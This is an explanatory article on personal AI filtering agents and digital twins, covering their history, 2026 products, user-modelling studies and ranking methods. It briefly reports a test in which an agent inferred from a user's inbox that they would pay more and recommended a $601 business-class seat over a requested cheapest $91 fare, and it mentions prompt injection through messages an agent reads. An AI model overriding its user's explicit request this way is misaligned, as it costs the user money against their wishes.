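# Personal digital twins and personal bots as filters between people and the information they receive

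## What a filtering agent is and where the idea came from

A filtering agent is software that reads incoming information for one person and decides what that person sees, in what order and in what form. The information can be email, chat messages, news articles, social media posts, calendar changes or bank alerts. The agent checks each inbox and feed so the person doesn't have to, and sends them a short briefing, a text message or an occasional alert. Withheld items are those the agent read but did not pass on.

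To choose on someone's behalf, the agent needs a user model, which is whatever it stores or infers about that person. A user model can be as simple as a list of topics the user typed in. A personal digital twin is a much more detailed user model that represents one person's preferences, values and habits well enough to predict what that person would want or decide. Part of the user model is usually stored in the agent's memory, the notes it keeps between sessions and rereads when handling later requests.

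The operator is the company or person that runs the agent and sets its standing instructions. A platform agent is one that a platform company controls and builds to serve its own interests. An agent advocate is one that its user controls and that serves only that user. Most real products fall somewhere between the two. A technically able person can also act as their own operator by using an open-weight model, an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware.

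### Twins, clones and advertising profiles

People use "digital twin" for several different things. In the Metro US interview *Ready for the future?*, the futurist John Smart, who founded the Acceleration Studies Foundation, used the term broadly. He described a simulation of a person's values, interests and goals that guides its owner toward better information. It also screens calls and writes simple emails while the owner sleeps, perhaps with the owner's face. Smart also mentioned a startup that hoped to build agents to speak to a person's family after that person's death.

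A filtering twin sends its output to its owner, and it succeeds if the owner learns what they would have wanted to know. An agent that talks to other people in its owner's place is better called a clone, and it succeeds if those people find the imitation convincing. Software could copy someone's email style very well and still fail to predict which of tomorrow's emails that person would regret missing. Commercial products tend to combine the two roles, since an agent that reads the mail can also draft the replies.

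A company's advertising profile of a person resembles a filtering twin more closely than a clone does. Both the profile and the twin model the person's interests, and both can be built from the same clicks and messages. The difference is that the company uses the profile to predict what the person will buy or click on, and advertisers pay for the benefit. Because the contents overlap, only rules about use keep a twin from also serving as an advertising profile. Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, reported that Meta, which makes its money from advertising, promised at the launch that conversations with Muse would be kept separate from advertising.

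### Spam filters and recommendation systems

Software has sorted people's information for decades, and two familiar kinds do part of a filtering agent's job.

| | Spam filter | Platform recommendation system | Filtering agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it serves | The mailbox's owner and the mail provider | The platform, which profits from attention and sales | The user, as far as the operator's interests allow |
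| What it covers | One mailbox | One platform's own posts, videos or products | Every account and site the user connects, plus the open web |
| What it decides | Inbox or spam folder | Which items appear, and in what order | What to pass on, in what order, when and by which channel |
| Whether it rewrites | No | Rarely; items mostly appear in their authors' words | Routinely: it shortens, merges and paraphrases |

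The number of sources an agent covers matters because separate filters make different mistakes. If a social network ranks a story too low for a reader to notice, the reader may still see it in a newsletter or group chat. A single agent that filters all three can miss the story in each of them for the same reason.

Rewriting is the larger change because the user of a filtering agent may read only the agent's one-sentence summary of an article, and cannot tell from that summary alone what the agent left out. A recommendation system can hide an article, but a reader who finds it still reads what the journalist wrote. A spam folder keeps the original messages, so the owner can check them.

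### The idea from 1994 to 2018

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, made an early case for such software in *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload* (1994). Computers of the time worked by direct manipulation, which meant that the user had to start every task and watch for every event. In a passage held in Elon University's database of early predictions about the internet, Maes argued that direct manipulation would have to be replaced because news, mail and entertainment were all moving onto computers while the number of untrained users grew. Maes proposed the interface agent, a program that works like a personal assistant. According to the article's abstract, also in Elon University's collection, the agent becomes competent by learning from its user and from agents that assist other users.

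A new agent that learns from other people's agents can make decent guesses before it has watched its own user for long, but this also means that strangers' tastes shape what that user sees. Filtering was part of the research from the beginning. The article's references include a 1993 paper by Sheth and Maes on evolving agents for personalized information filtering, and Sheth's MIT thesis on the same subject. Maes then helped found Firefly Network, one of the first companies to sell personalization and profiling technology, and Microsoft bought the company in 1998.

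In a 1995 *Wired* interview that Elon University also records, Maes went further, calling agents the only solution to the complexity of the online world and doubting that better interfaces would be enough.

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for early work on virtual reality, argued against agents in *Agents of Alienation* (1995). He said that good interfaces for finding and filtering information are much harder to make than agents, and that making them is the real work of the information age. In his view, lazy programmers produced agents instead.

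Lanier began with practical objections that still hold up. He argued that if people see the world through agents, advertisers will turn to controlling the agents, through bribery or hacking. Agents will also resemble one another more than people do, so they will become a new bottleneck in a network meant to be open to everyone. And an agent's model of its user will be a cartoon. In Lanier's example, an agent files a person interested in Balinese ritual under "travel" and sends them a travel game show. The person can respond only to the cartoon version of the world they are shown, and their response confirms the agent's model. In *My Problem with Agents* he compared agents to television commercials, which he said had also seemed practical and had made a whole medium ugly and stupid.

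Lanier considered these side issues. His main charge was that agents make people "redefine themselves into lesser beings". He held that an agent can be the same program as an ordinary filter, and that what makes it an agent is that the user has given up understanding and editing what it does. Such a user defers to the software because it is supposed to be smart, starts to think of it as a person, and ends up keeping to the habits and categories it can represent. His evidence was thin. He pointed to owners of the Newton, Apple's early handheld computer, who he said contorted the way they took notes to make the device look clever.

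In the essay, Lanier imagined a defender of agents who proposes letting users see and edit the profile. He conceded that this would satisfy him completely, although he would no longer call the result an agent. Much of his disagreement with Maes is therefore about whether the user can inspect the model. Even so, Lanier reported that Nicholas Negroponte, whose *Wired* columns promoted agents as the future of computing, thought it irresponsible to make the argument against agents in public.

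Smart made a detailed model of the user central to the idea. Afflictor's *Twins Will Start Out Primitive* reproduces the opening of his essay *The Cybertwin*, in which he guessed that good conversational interfaces, and "cybertwins" with them, would arrive between about 2015 and 2020. A twin would build a crude model of its user's preferences and values from archived email, other writings, recordings from wearable devices and spoken feedback. It would soon become good at filtering streams of information, and later it would guide purchases and even votes. His dates were several years too early, but agents in 2026 read roughly the material he listed. Smart expected twins to make society much more democratic by protecting their users' interests. In the Metro interview he also expected companies such as Google to supply many of the twins, alongside open-source developers. These two expectations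 are in tension, because such companies have interests of their own.

Daniel Miessler, who writes a newsletter on security and AI, returned to Lanier's worry about advertisers. In a later post, he recalls predicting in 2016 that much of marketing would soon target people's AI assistants instead of the people themselves. He calls the assistant a person's "primary filter for reality", which determines what media they watch, what news they read and which events stand out. Anyone who wants to influence the person, whether to sell, teach or spread propaganda, must then convince the assistant that its user wants to see the material. The security consequence, he writes, is that whoever controls someone's assistant has a lot of control over that person.

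*The Algorithm Of You* (2018), by the market-research firm Forrester, gives the strictest definition of a personal digital twin, "an algorithm owned by an individual, optimized for his or her personal objectives". The algorithm filters out content that works against the person's goals and picks out opportunities that serve them. Its owner could tune it for close personalization or for serendipity. Forrester was writing for businesses and promised them less wasted marketing and more valuable customers, reasoning that businesses that got through the filter would reach people who wanted to hear from them.

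This definition has two separate parts, a model of a person and that person's ownership of the model. The industry has since built such models, but mostly without that ownership. The companies that offer the best-known consumer agents of late 2026 all run them on computers they own or rent.

### Filtering agents on the market in late 2026

OpenAI's filtering agent grew out of a briefing service. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) announced a preview of the service, which did research without a prompt and delivered updates based on the user's chats, feedback and connected apps. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the company introduced dots, always-on agents inside ChatGPT, on September 29, 2026. They were available at first on its more expensive plans, and by December OpenAI had extended them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide.

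A dot can read email and calendars from Google, Microsoft or iCloud, files in Google Drive, and health and financial data if the user chooses to share them. In OpenAI's examples, it tells the user about changes they might have missed, such as an unexpected rise in the internet bill, a clash in the schedule of a volunteer event, or an increase in the price of a subscription. The company also advertises dots for executives that filter Slack and email and flag the decisions their teams are waiting for. TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching* mentions a morning report drawn from the calendar. A dot with no task keeps looking through connected apps, but The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* notes that in this mode it can only read, and cannot send messages or change anything. Since late October, dots have also texted some American subscribers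 unprompted.

Anthropic (2026) opened a research preview of Claude Duet on October 21, with access through a waiting list in the United States. Duet reads the apps its user connects, such as email and calendars, and starts with some knowledge of the user from the memory in their existing Claude account, as CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* explains. Each morning it sends a brief with the day's most important items. Between briefs it is supposed to write only when something needs attention, and Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots* reports that users will be able to set how often it messages them and on what topics. Judging urgency is central to a filter's job, and Anthropic concedes that Duet can get it wrong, according to CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app*.

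Meta launched Muse in the United States on September 8, with a free version and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. Muse can connect to email, calendar, payment, health, shopping and smart-home apps. Users choose the connections and can revoke them, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026). Muse works in the background and returns to the user when something changes or when it needs approval. It also remembers details and makes unprompted suggestions. One example in ETV Bharat's *Meta Launches Muse, A Personal AI Agent* (2026) is a reminder of a friend's dietary needs before invitations go out. The market-intelligence firm Sensor Tower estimated about 2.8 million downloads in the first two weeks.

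Google's agent has the widest reach. It launched in May 2026 as Gemini Spark, for paying subscribers only. In November Google renamed it Tasks and made it free in six countries, according to UA.News' *Google opens free access to Tasks AI mode*. Infobae's *Google habilitó gratis en 190 países la función de Gemini* (2026) reports that on December 2 Google announced free access in 190 countries and territories, excluding the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria. Tasks can connect to Gmail, Calendar, Drive, YouTube, Maps and more than 50 outside apps, but each connection is off until the user turns it on. It can summarize or archive newsletters, unsubscribe from mailing lists and list urgent matters after a vacation. It can also run scheduled jobs, and Google's example is a review of the week's email every Monday at 9:00 that proposes a list of priorities.

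Noscroll, a startup's bot from April 2026, reads feeds for its users. Its founder, Nadav Hollander, wanted to leave the social network X without missing the news there. New users connect their X accounts, which gives the bot their likes, bookmarks and follows, and then tell it in ordinary language what to look for and what to ignore. The bot scans websites and social platforms and texts users highlights or links when it finds something worth reading (WAM, 2026).

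Noscroll's whole purpose is filtering. The four larger companies sell their agents mainly as helpers that carry out tasks, but doing those tasks also involves filtering. To report a price rise, for example, an agent has to read through the mail and leave most of it out. People may therefore get a filter without intending to.

### One morning, step by step

Suppose a teacher named Ruth wakes to 40 new emails (a dozen of them newsletters), 55 group chat messages, and about 400 posts and articles from the accounts and sites she follows. Her agent turns all this into a six-line briefing. It does this in six steps, though in a real product a single AI model may perform several of them in one pass.

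The agent first signs in to only the accounts that Ruth has connected and collects whatever has arrived since its last visit. Duet does this every few hours because constant checking would use up a subscriber's allowance. Reading text by strangers exposes the agent to prompt injection, in which someone puts text in a message or page so that an AI will treat it as an instruction.

It then consults the user model. Ruth's includes the name of her son's school, her negotiations over a new lease, an interest in local politics and a request for no football. She typed in some of this, and the software inferred the rest. OpenAI calls its version of this process "dreaming". A background program goes through many past conversations and writes an up-to-date description of the user. Such models do make mistakes, and any mistake in the description carries over into the steps that follow.

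The agent can now pass on a note from the school that pick-up is an hour early today and an email from the landlord, and hold back eleven of the newsletters. Other items are harder because Ruth's behaviour conflicts with her considered wishes. Her clicks suggest a taste for celebrity gossip, so an agent that learned only from them would send her gossip. But her reflective preference, meaning what she would want after thinking about it, may be to hear about the town council's plan to cut school budgets.

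The agent then rewrites what it passes on. It reduces a 600-word email from the landlord to one line saying that the rent goes up 4% in March and the landlord wants an answer by Friday. Both facts are correct, but the line omits an offer near the end of the email for a two-year lease at the old rent. The agent also reduces five articles about the council, from papers that disagree with one another, to a single sentence in its own even tone.

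The agent also chooses when to deliver each item and in what order. It texts Ruth about the school at 6:40 and holds everything else for the 7:00 briefing, where the council item comes last. She reads the briefing at a bus stop, and the bus arrives before she gets to that item.

Finally, the agent learns from Ruth's reaction. She replied to the landlord at once, so the agent ranks housing higher in its user model. She did not open the item about the council, and the agent may record a lack of interest when she only had a bus to catch. It learns nothing about the two-year lease, since Ruth cannot react to an offer she never saw. Unless she comes across a withheld item some other way, the agent has no evidence that it was wrong to withhold it, and this is enough to start Lanier's self-confirming cartoon.

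## How the agent builds a model of its user

Ruth's agent could easily misread why she didn't open the item about the town council, but behaviour is only one source for a user model. An agent can also draw on instructions Ruth types, an interview with her, its own notes about her, or further training on her writing. Most products combine several of these.

### What goes in and what the agent keeps

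An agent can infer things about its user, Ruth, from her behaviour, without any extra effort from her. It uses what she opens, answers, likes and ignores, along with the text of her messages. Recommendation systems have long turned this kind of data into numbers, such as a weight for each topic. A language model can also turn it into sentences, such as "Ruth is looking for a cheaper apartment".

Those sentences can go well beyond the evidence. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) describes a test in which a user asked for the cheapest flight to Chicago. The agent had access to the user's inbox, found three emails about finance and inferred that the user would be willing to pay more. It recommended a $601 business-class seat although a $91 ticket was available.

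People's writing is also weak evidence of their personality. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four language models people's Facebook posts and had the models fill in a 60-question personality test as each person would. Reading the posts did not consistently bring the models' answers closer to the people's real scores than answering without them. The models were more accurate for people near the middle of the scale than for people at the extremes, and longer extracts did not reliably reduce the error. All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, so a current one might get more out of the same posts.

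Instructions are easier to check. The agent stores Ruth's sentence as she wrote it and rereads it with every batch of items, so she can see and change it. But a short sentence covers few of the cases that come up. "No football" does not settle whether she wants to know that a match will close the road to her school on Saturday.

An interview is meant to find such cases in advance. The software asks a question and uses the answer to choose the next one. Afterwards it keeps the whole transcript or condenses it into a page of rules. The interview takes up the user's time, and its questions can suggest ideas the user didn't have before.

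The agent keeps what it learns by any of these routes in a written memory, as notes such as "negotiating a new lease". It may search for the notes that fit the task instead of rereading them all, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The search may miss the note that matters. Notes also go out of date, for example when Ruth signs the lease without telling the agent. They can also lose their context, as when "dislikes long emails" was true only during exam week.

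Fine-tuning changes the AI model itself. Developers continue training a general model on one person's emails, essays or transcripts, adjusting its internal parameters so that it predicts that person's words better. *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* (Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani, 2026) explains that the model picks up the person's tone, style and preferences this way, and that developers can add retrieval to supply the facts. Where the personal data is thin, the model's output reflects people in general instead. The model stays the same after training, even as the person changes. Ruth could delete a mistaken note, but she has no practical way to find a mistake among billions of parameters.

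### One reader, one topic, three signals

Suppose Ruth's local paper covers crime heavily. She opens nearly every crime story, usually late at night. In January, after a bad week, she typed "no crime news" into her agent's settings. But if a friend went through a month of those stories with her, she would say she wants to hear about break-ins on her own street and the vote on the police budget, and nothing about murders three counties away.

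An agent will send her the murders if it follows her clicks and withhold the break-ins if it follows her instruction. She described the briefing she wants only in her answer to the friend, which the agent never heard.

These signals differ because Ruth gives them under different conditions. She clicks in a second, in response to a headline, and can choose only from what is already on the screen. The click doesn't show whether she was glad afterwards. She wrote her instruction at a calmer moment, but in very broad terms and before she had seen the stories it would remove. She needs time and examples to form a reflective preference, and may not have one until somebody asks.

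Jon Kleinberg and colleagues call part of this difficulty the inversion problem, in which software learns to predict what people do without inferring the state of mind behind it. Research on recommendation systems has found that ranking by clicks, viewing time and likes can leave users significantly worse off.

People don't necessarily get a better agent by writing down what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports an experiment in which subjects could delegate to an AI agent that had learned from their choices or to one that worked from their stated preferences. For about three-quarters of the subjects, the agent that had learned from choices matched them at least as well. Those who picked the agent with the stated preferences believed on average that it would do better, but it did worse. Choices in an experiment are probably more deliberate than late-night clicks, though,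 and the experiment tested how well an agent matches someone, not what that person would endorse on reflection.

### Interviewing people about their feeds

Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, tested whether an interview can draw out what people fail to write down. They describe an "articulation gap", in which people want a custom feed but do not foresee the decisions it involves, such as how much sarcasm to allow in a feed of light humour.

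The 400 American participants each began by describing a feed in their own words. The posts came from Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds from its public posts. Half of the participants then answered a language model's questions about the feed's purpose, then its topics, and then what made a post welcome or unwelcome, including its tone and emotional effect. After each answer, they marked how much that preference mattered. The system turned the conversation into a detailed specification, which it used to discard irrelevant posts and score the rest.

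The other half wrote a second description by hand, with written advice to think about the same matters. This control group was necessary because people's second attempts might be better than their first. All participants then rated the top 20 posts in both of their feeds and said which they preferred.

| How participants made their second feed | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
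|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Own description, with written advice | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The interview helped modestly. Participants liked 56% of the posts in the interview feed, compared with 50% in their first feed, and disliked 22%, compared with 28%. In a feed of 20 posts, that is about one more post they liked and one fewer they disliked. Written advice alone produced no reliable gain.

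The gains came from asking about details that participants had left out. One participant had asked for news of "my community", and the interviewer asked where that was. The resulting feed covered northeast Ohio, and the participant noticed fewer irrelevant weather alerts.

Many of those who preferred their first feed found the interview version too narrow or repetitive. One participant who wanted Star Wars posts got fewer of them after the interview, because few were available and the extra preferences diluted the main one. The system never told participants what posts were available, so they could ask for ones that did not exist.

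The interview also changed the preferences it was supposed to record. Participants often adopted the interviewer's suggestions, and some copied and pasted them. Popowski and colleagues conclude that people often construct their preferences during such a conversation. Interviewed participants also became harder to please and rated even their first feeds lower than the other group did. An interview can get closer to Ruth's reflective preference than her clicks do, but her answers depend partly on the examples the interviewer offers, which the operator controls. The experiment took place in a single session, so it did not test whether the preference for the interview feed would last.

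### Inferring motives from behaviour

Another approach tries to infer the user's motives without interrupting them. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) describes a system that takes screenshots of a person's computer over several days. A language model first writes plain observations about what the person did. It then groups observations that repeat a pattern or contradict one another, and proposes a motive to explain each group. One observation can belong to several groups. The system does this for each day, then repeats the process on the daily results to separate lasting motives from passing ones.

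In one example, a researcher called Amy asks ChatGPT to make her paper more theoretically grounded, then backs off because the result sounds pretentious. From this and other observations, the system infers that she wants to show theoretical sophistication but worries about seeming inaccessible. A filter could use such inferences. If Ruth reads crime stories because she worries about her son's walk to school, an agent that inferred this could send her the new crossing times and leave out the murder stories.

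Nine people tested the method by recording their screens for at least four days and then rating statements about themselves on a scale from −3 to +3. Some statements came from behaviour latticing and others from the General User Model, an earlier system that mostly records facts and preferences. The participants gave 174 ratings in all. Latticing averaged 1.17 for revealing something important about who they were, compared with −0.37 for the earlier system. It averaged 1.30 for accuracy, compared with 1.72 for the earlier system. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, but with nine people the test could easily have missed a real loss.

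Twelve other people rated 140 actions that an AI agent proposed for tasks they were working on. The proposals scored 4.60 out of 7 for addressing the person's underlying needs when the agent had the inferred motives, and 3.84 when it had only facts about the task. Both versions scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness.

Participants were impressed, and one said a therapist would have needed several sessions to reach the same conclusion. Their reaction is weak evidence that the insights were accurate, because psychologists have known since the 1940s that people readily accept vague personality descriptions as uniquely true of themselves. A stricter test would mix in insights about somebody else and see whether participants could pick out their own.

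The system observed one participant only during spring break and wrongly took her behaviour that week as typical. It told another that the time he spent cooking with friends conflicted with his research. He agreed that the two were in tension but did not see this as a problem, and the statement left him wondering whether his life was in disarray. A filter that made the same judgement might hold back his friends' dinner invitations on workdays.

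### How well twins predict people

Most of the evidence on how well twins predict their owners comes from surveys and experiments, where researchers can compare the twin's answers with the person's own.

The best-known early study is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on current issues. To make each twin, the researchers put the person's whole transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person. The twins then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and behaviour.

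The twins gave the same answer as the person 69% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated 81% of their own answers. The usually quoted figure of 85% is 69 divided by 81, so it measures the twins' accuracy relative to the participants' own consistency. Reading it as the share of answers the twins got right overrates them. A model given only a person's age, gender, race and politics reached 71% on the same adjusted scale, so using the interview raised the score by about 14 points. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the result covers recorded answers to questionnaires and tasks, not live interaction or change over time.

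A public dataset called Twin-2K-500, which holds more than 500 answers from each of about 2,000 people, seemed to confirm the result. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) gives the accuracy of the dataset's twins as 71.7%, or about 88% of the people's consistency with their own answers.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited people from that dataset back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on topics including hiring algorithms, privacy and the sharing of news articles. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the twins' average accuracy was 0.748. A model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and one given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746. Random answers scored 0.629. By this measure, hundreds of personal answers added almost nothing to the twins' accuracy.

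The twins did somewhat better on correlation, which here measures whether people who score high on a question also have twins that score high, with 1 being a perfect match. The full twins averaged 0.20, compared with 0.15 for twins given only demographics and 0.08 for twins given no personal information.

A model can match a group's average and still miss the differences between individuals. Suppose five people rate their interest in council news from 1 to 7, and their answers are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. A model that predicts 4 for everyone gets the average exactly right but cannot distinguish the least interested person from the most interested. Its predictions are off by 1.2 points on average, and since the scale spans 6 points, its accuracy by Peng and colleagues' formula is 1 − 1.2/6, or 0.80. A second model that predicts 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 is off by one point for each person, for an accuracy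 of 0.83, but ranks all five in the correct order.

For this reason, *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) scores twins on closeness, rank order, and whether their answers vary as much as people's. In the mega-study, the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and they were closer to the answers of the model given no personal information than to those of the people they were modeled on.

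A filter built on such a twin would send much the same briefing to everyone of Ruth's age, job and politics. Much of it would be useful, since any parent wants to know that school ends early, but it would leave out things that matter to Ruth and not to people like her.

Peng and colleagues found other distortions that would affect a news filter. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views, and correlations were lower on political questions. The twins also tended to show knowledge their owners lacked, and they rated targeted advertising as less of an intrusion on privacy than their owners did.

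### What the 2026 studies add

In a November 2026 revision of their study, Park and colleagues ran the twins on a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gave some of them survey answers as well as the interview.

| What the model had to go on | Answers that matched the person's |
|---|---|
| Demographics only | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Interview and survey answers, with a fine-tuned model | 75.2% |
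| The person's own answers, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The fine-tuned model was a smaller, open-weight one trained on other participants' answers. It learned how people with a given background and interview tend to respond, which is different from training on one person's emails. Fine-tuning does not always help. GPT-4.1 did no better after Peng's team fine-tuned it on the Twin-2K-500 data.

The revision also shows that personal detail can make a twin's answers less generic. With demographics alone, the model's answers matched those it gave with no information about the person 75% of the time, and the person's own answers 61% of the time. With the interview and survey answers, these figures were 64% and 73%.

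The extra detail did not help the twins predict behaviour, however. In five economic games played for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger, the twins predicted people's choices no better than the group average did. The models' choices tended to be more calculated to maximise earnings than the participants' were.

Park's twins look much better than Peng's, most likely because the two studies asked different kinds of questions. Survey questions about attitudes resemble what people have already said in interviews and other surveys. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contain the answer to about one question in ten and evidence for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. Peng's questions mostly involved new material. Peng's team also tried newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, but the results were no better overall, so a weak model probably doesn't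 fully explain the gap.

Other work from 2026 is closer to Peng's findings. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, built models of members of a Dutch survey panel and tested them on answers the same people gave later. Personal histories helped the models match the overall spread of answers, but their ability to predict individuals remained limited. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reviews other studies with the same pattern. In one, which used European survey data, the models recovered almost nothing about individuals, no matter how well they matched the totals. In another, covering 67,201 people in 74 countries, the match with individuals was systematic but modest.

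Sorting tomorrow's email is more like Peng's test than Park's, because the items are new and the twin has to predict what Ruth would do or regret, which she may never have described to anyone. None of these experiments had a twin sort someone's inbox.

A short profile can do nearly as well as a long one. When Park's team removed a random 80% of each interview, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Peng's team replaced about 128,000 characters of answers with a summary of about 13,000 and saw very similar performance. Ruth could read and correct a profile that short.

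### Whether "twin" is the right word

Annoni and colleagues argue that the word "twin" misleads people. The term comes from engineering, where a digital twin is a model of a physical system, such as a turbine, that is continuously updated with measurements. By that standard, a car's dashboard display is a digital twin, but a detailed, static 3D model of the car is not. Engineers can measure how closely the model follows the machine, and nobody confuses the two.

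Annoni and colleagues consider three things the word might mean when applied to a person. On a behaviourist reading, the system only has to produce output that people who know the person could not distinguish from the person's own. They cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Experts on his work and readers of a philosophy blog saw his answers to ten questions alongside the model's and could largely tell which were his.

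On a representational reading, the system would also need the knowledge, memories and experiences that make up the person's outlook, and it would have to act as one consistent character at work, at home and among friends. Digital records capture only a small part of a life and leave out most thoughts and feelings. On a phenomenal reading, the twin would also have to experience things much as the person does. The paper regards current language models as almost certainly not conscious and concludes that they fail on every reading.

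A filter does not need consciousness, so the accuracy results bear on the other two readings. Peng's results support the complaint about missing information. Annoni and colleagues imagine a twin of the philosopher Derek Parfit that correctly predicts his love of photography, but only because many people in his demographic share it. Similarly, in the mega-study, the full twins' answers were about twice as close to the demographics-only twins' answers as to the real people's answers.

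Park's revision makes the behaviourist verdict look too sweeping. Twins that match 73% of a person's survey answers come close on that narrow task, since the person repeats only 80% of their own answers when asked again. But multiple-choice answers are much easier to imitate than a philosopher's prose. The behaviourist test also suits a clone better than a filter, because a filter doesn't need to sound like Ruth.

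The objection that a twin is a frozen snapshot applies more to a fine-tuned model than to an agent that rewrites its notes every day, though even those notes can hold a user to old habits. Such an agent has the steady stream of data that engineers require of a digital twin, but it can't measure what Ruth wanted the way a sensor measures a turbine's temperature. It can only infer it from clues, such as an email she opened.

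Annoni and colleagues mention "role-playing system" and "linguistic pattern engine" as more honest names than "twin". *From Role to Person* (2026) keeps the word, but its "twin agents", which deal with a person's colleagues, are supposed to represent the person without replicating them, so impersonation counts as a failure. For a filter, the term "user model" is accurate and implies less. Annoni and colleagues fear that "twin" encourages misplaced trust. If it does, people who believe that a copy of themselves is choosing their news will see little reason to check what it withheld.

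## How the agent selects and ranks what gets through

The agent has to turn its model of the user into a decision about each email, post and article. It can collect candidates, score each one against what the user cares about, withhold those that score below a threshold, and rank the rest.

### Collecting candidates

An agent can't pass on an item it never read. This hardly limits the agent in Ruth's mailbox, where it can read everything that arrives. On a social network, it usually has to start from posts that the platform's recommendation system has picked for her. *InstructAgent* (2025) describes such an agent as a shield, because the user sees the platform's list only after the agent has rearranged it.

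Reordering a platform's list can't add items the platform left out. *AgentRecommender* (Sato, 2026) uses a language model to search for more. The model starts with the ten items a site recommends on the page for, say, a film. It opens the page of the item it judges most likely to lead to useful recommendations and adds the recommendations there to its collection. After eight rounds, it chooses ten items from everything it has collected.

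In one test, the goal was a list with five films from before 1990 and five later ones. The exploring agent achieved this for 68 of 100 users, while the *InstructAgent* method, which only rearranges items, never did. With household products from Amazon, where the goal was five cheaper and five more expensive items, the exploring agent succeeded 64% of the time and *InstructAgent* 16%.

The zero was inevitable because rearranging ten items to fill ten places leaves the same ten items. Sato also simulated the sites from old datasets and checked whether the lists had the requested mix, but did not ask anyone whether they liked the lists. Still, the gap shows how much the first step affects the result. Even the exploring agent can reach only what the platform's recommendations lead to.

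*The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (2026) studies a different arrangement, in which several platforms compete for places on a short list by submitting items to the user's agent and explaining why each one suits the user. The agent checks the platforms' later claims against how earlier recommendations turned out. This would widen the choice but also give platforms a reason to write whatever explanations the agent finds convincing.

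### Scoring and cutting

A simple way to score an item is to rate it on each thing the user cares about and add up the ratings, counting some more heavily than others:

s(i) = r(i,1) × w(1) + r(i,2) × w(2) + … + r(i,V) × w(V)

- i is the item.
- V is the number of values the user has chosen, and v is any one of them. A value here can be anything from compassion to football.
- r(i,v) is how strongly item i expresses value v: 0 for not at all, 1 for weakly, 2 for strongly.
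- w(v) is the weight the user puts on value v, from −1 (much less of this) to 1 (much more).
- s(i) is the item's total score.

The agent shows the user item i if its score s(i) is at least the threshold t. It lists these items from the highest score to the lowest.

Suppose Ruth has chosen three values and her threshold is 1.

| Item | Affects her family or work (weight 1) | Local politics (weight 0.6) | Football (weight −0.8) | Score | Result |
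|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council plans to cut school budgets | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2.2 | Passed, listed first |
| Pick-up at her son's school is early today | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | Passed, listed second |
| Football match will close the road to the school where she teaches | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.4 | Withheld |
| Report on last night's match | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1.6 | Withheld |

The agent rates all four items correctly but still makes two mistakes. It lists the council's plan above a change that affects Ruth this afternoon, because the sum doesn't include urgency. It also withholds the road closure, because her dislike of football offsets most of what the item scores for relevance to her work.

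A designer can fix the second mistake by giving some preferences priority over the sum. *Bonsai* (2025), a tool that builds social media feeds from written preferences, uses a language model to decide whether to include each post and what priority to give it. Posts that match something the user always wants to see get a priority of 8 to 10, and those that match something the user wants more of get 4 to 7. The model also has instructions to include neutral posts liberally to keep the feed varied. If Ruth had asked to always see anything that affects her commute, news of the road closure would have reached her.

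An agent can also let a language model choose from the whole list without the arithmetic, as Sato's does in its final step. This handles unusual cases like the road closure better, but the user has no weights to inspect and adjust.

The threshold can also differ from user to user. Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues (2026), in *Who Decides What Is Harmful?*, built a filter for hateful comments that keeps separate thresholds for each user on ten dimensions, such as insult and violence. The scores measure harm, so the filter hides comments that score too high. When a user flags a comment, the filter lowers the thresholds that the comment stayed under. It raises them when a user doesn't flag a comment that is harsher than expected. Users can't react to hidden comments, so the filter gets less evidence that it is too strict than that it is too lenient.

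### Alexandria

In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) used the weighted sum above in a browser extension that lets people rerank their X feeds. The extension has no threshold and only changes the order of the posts.

The researchers began with 145 values from six published lists, three from psychology and three from research on social media and recommendation systems. They removed values that a reader couldn't identify in a single post, such as diversity of content, and merged those that tended to appear in the same posts. This left 78 values, including "Wisdom", "Equality" and "Spam, Reposts, Bots".

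A user picks which values to see more or less of and sets the strength of each with a slider. The extension then scrolls through the user's "For You" feed in the background and collects about 70 posts. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, rates each post from 0 to 2 on each of those values, and the extension sorts the posts by score. The process takes five to ten seconds and repeats as the user scrolls.

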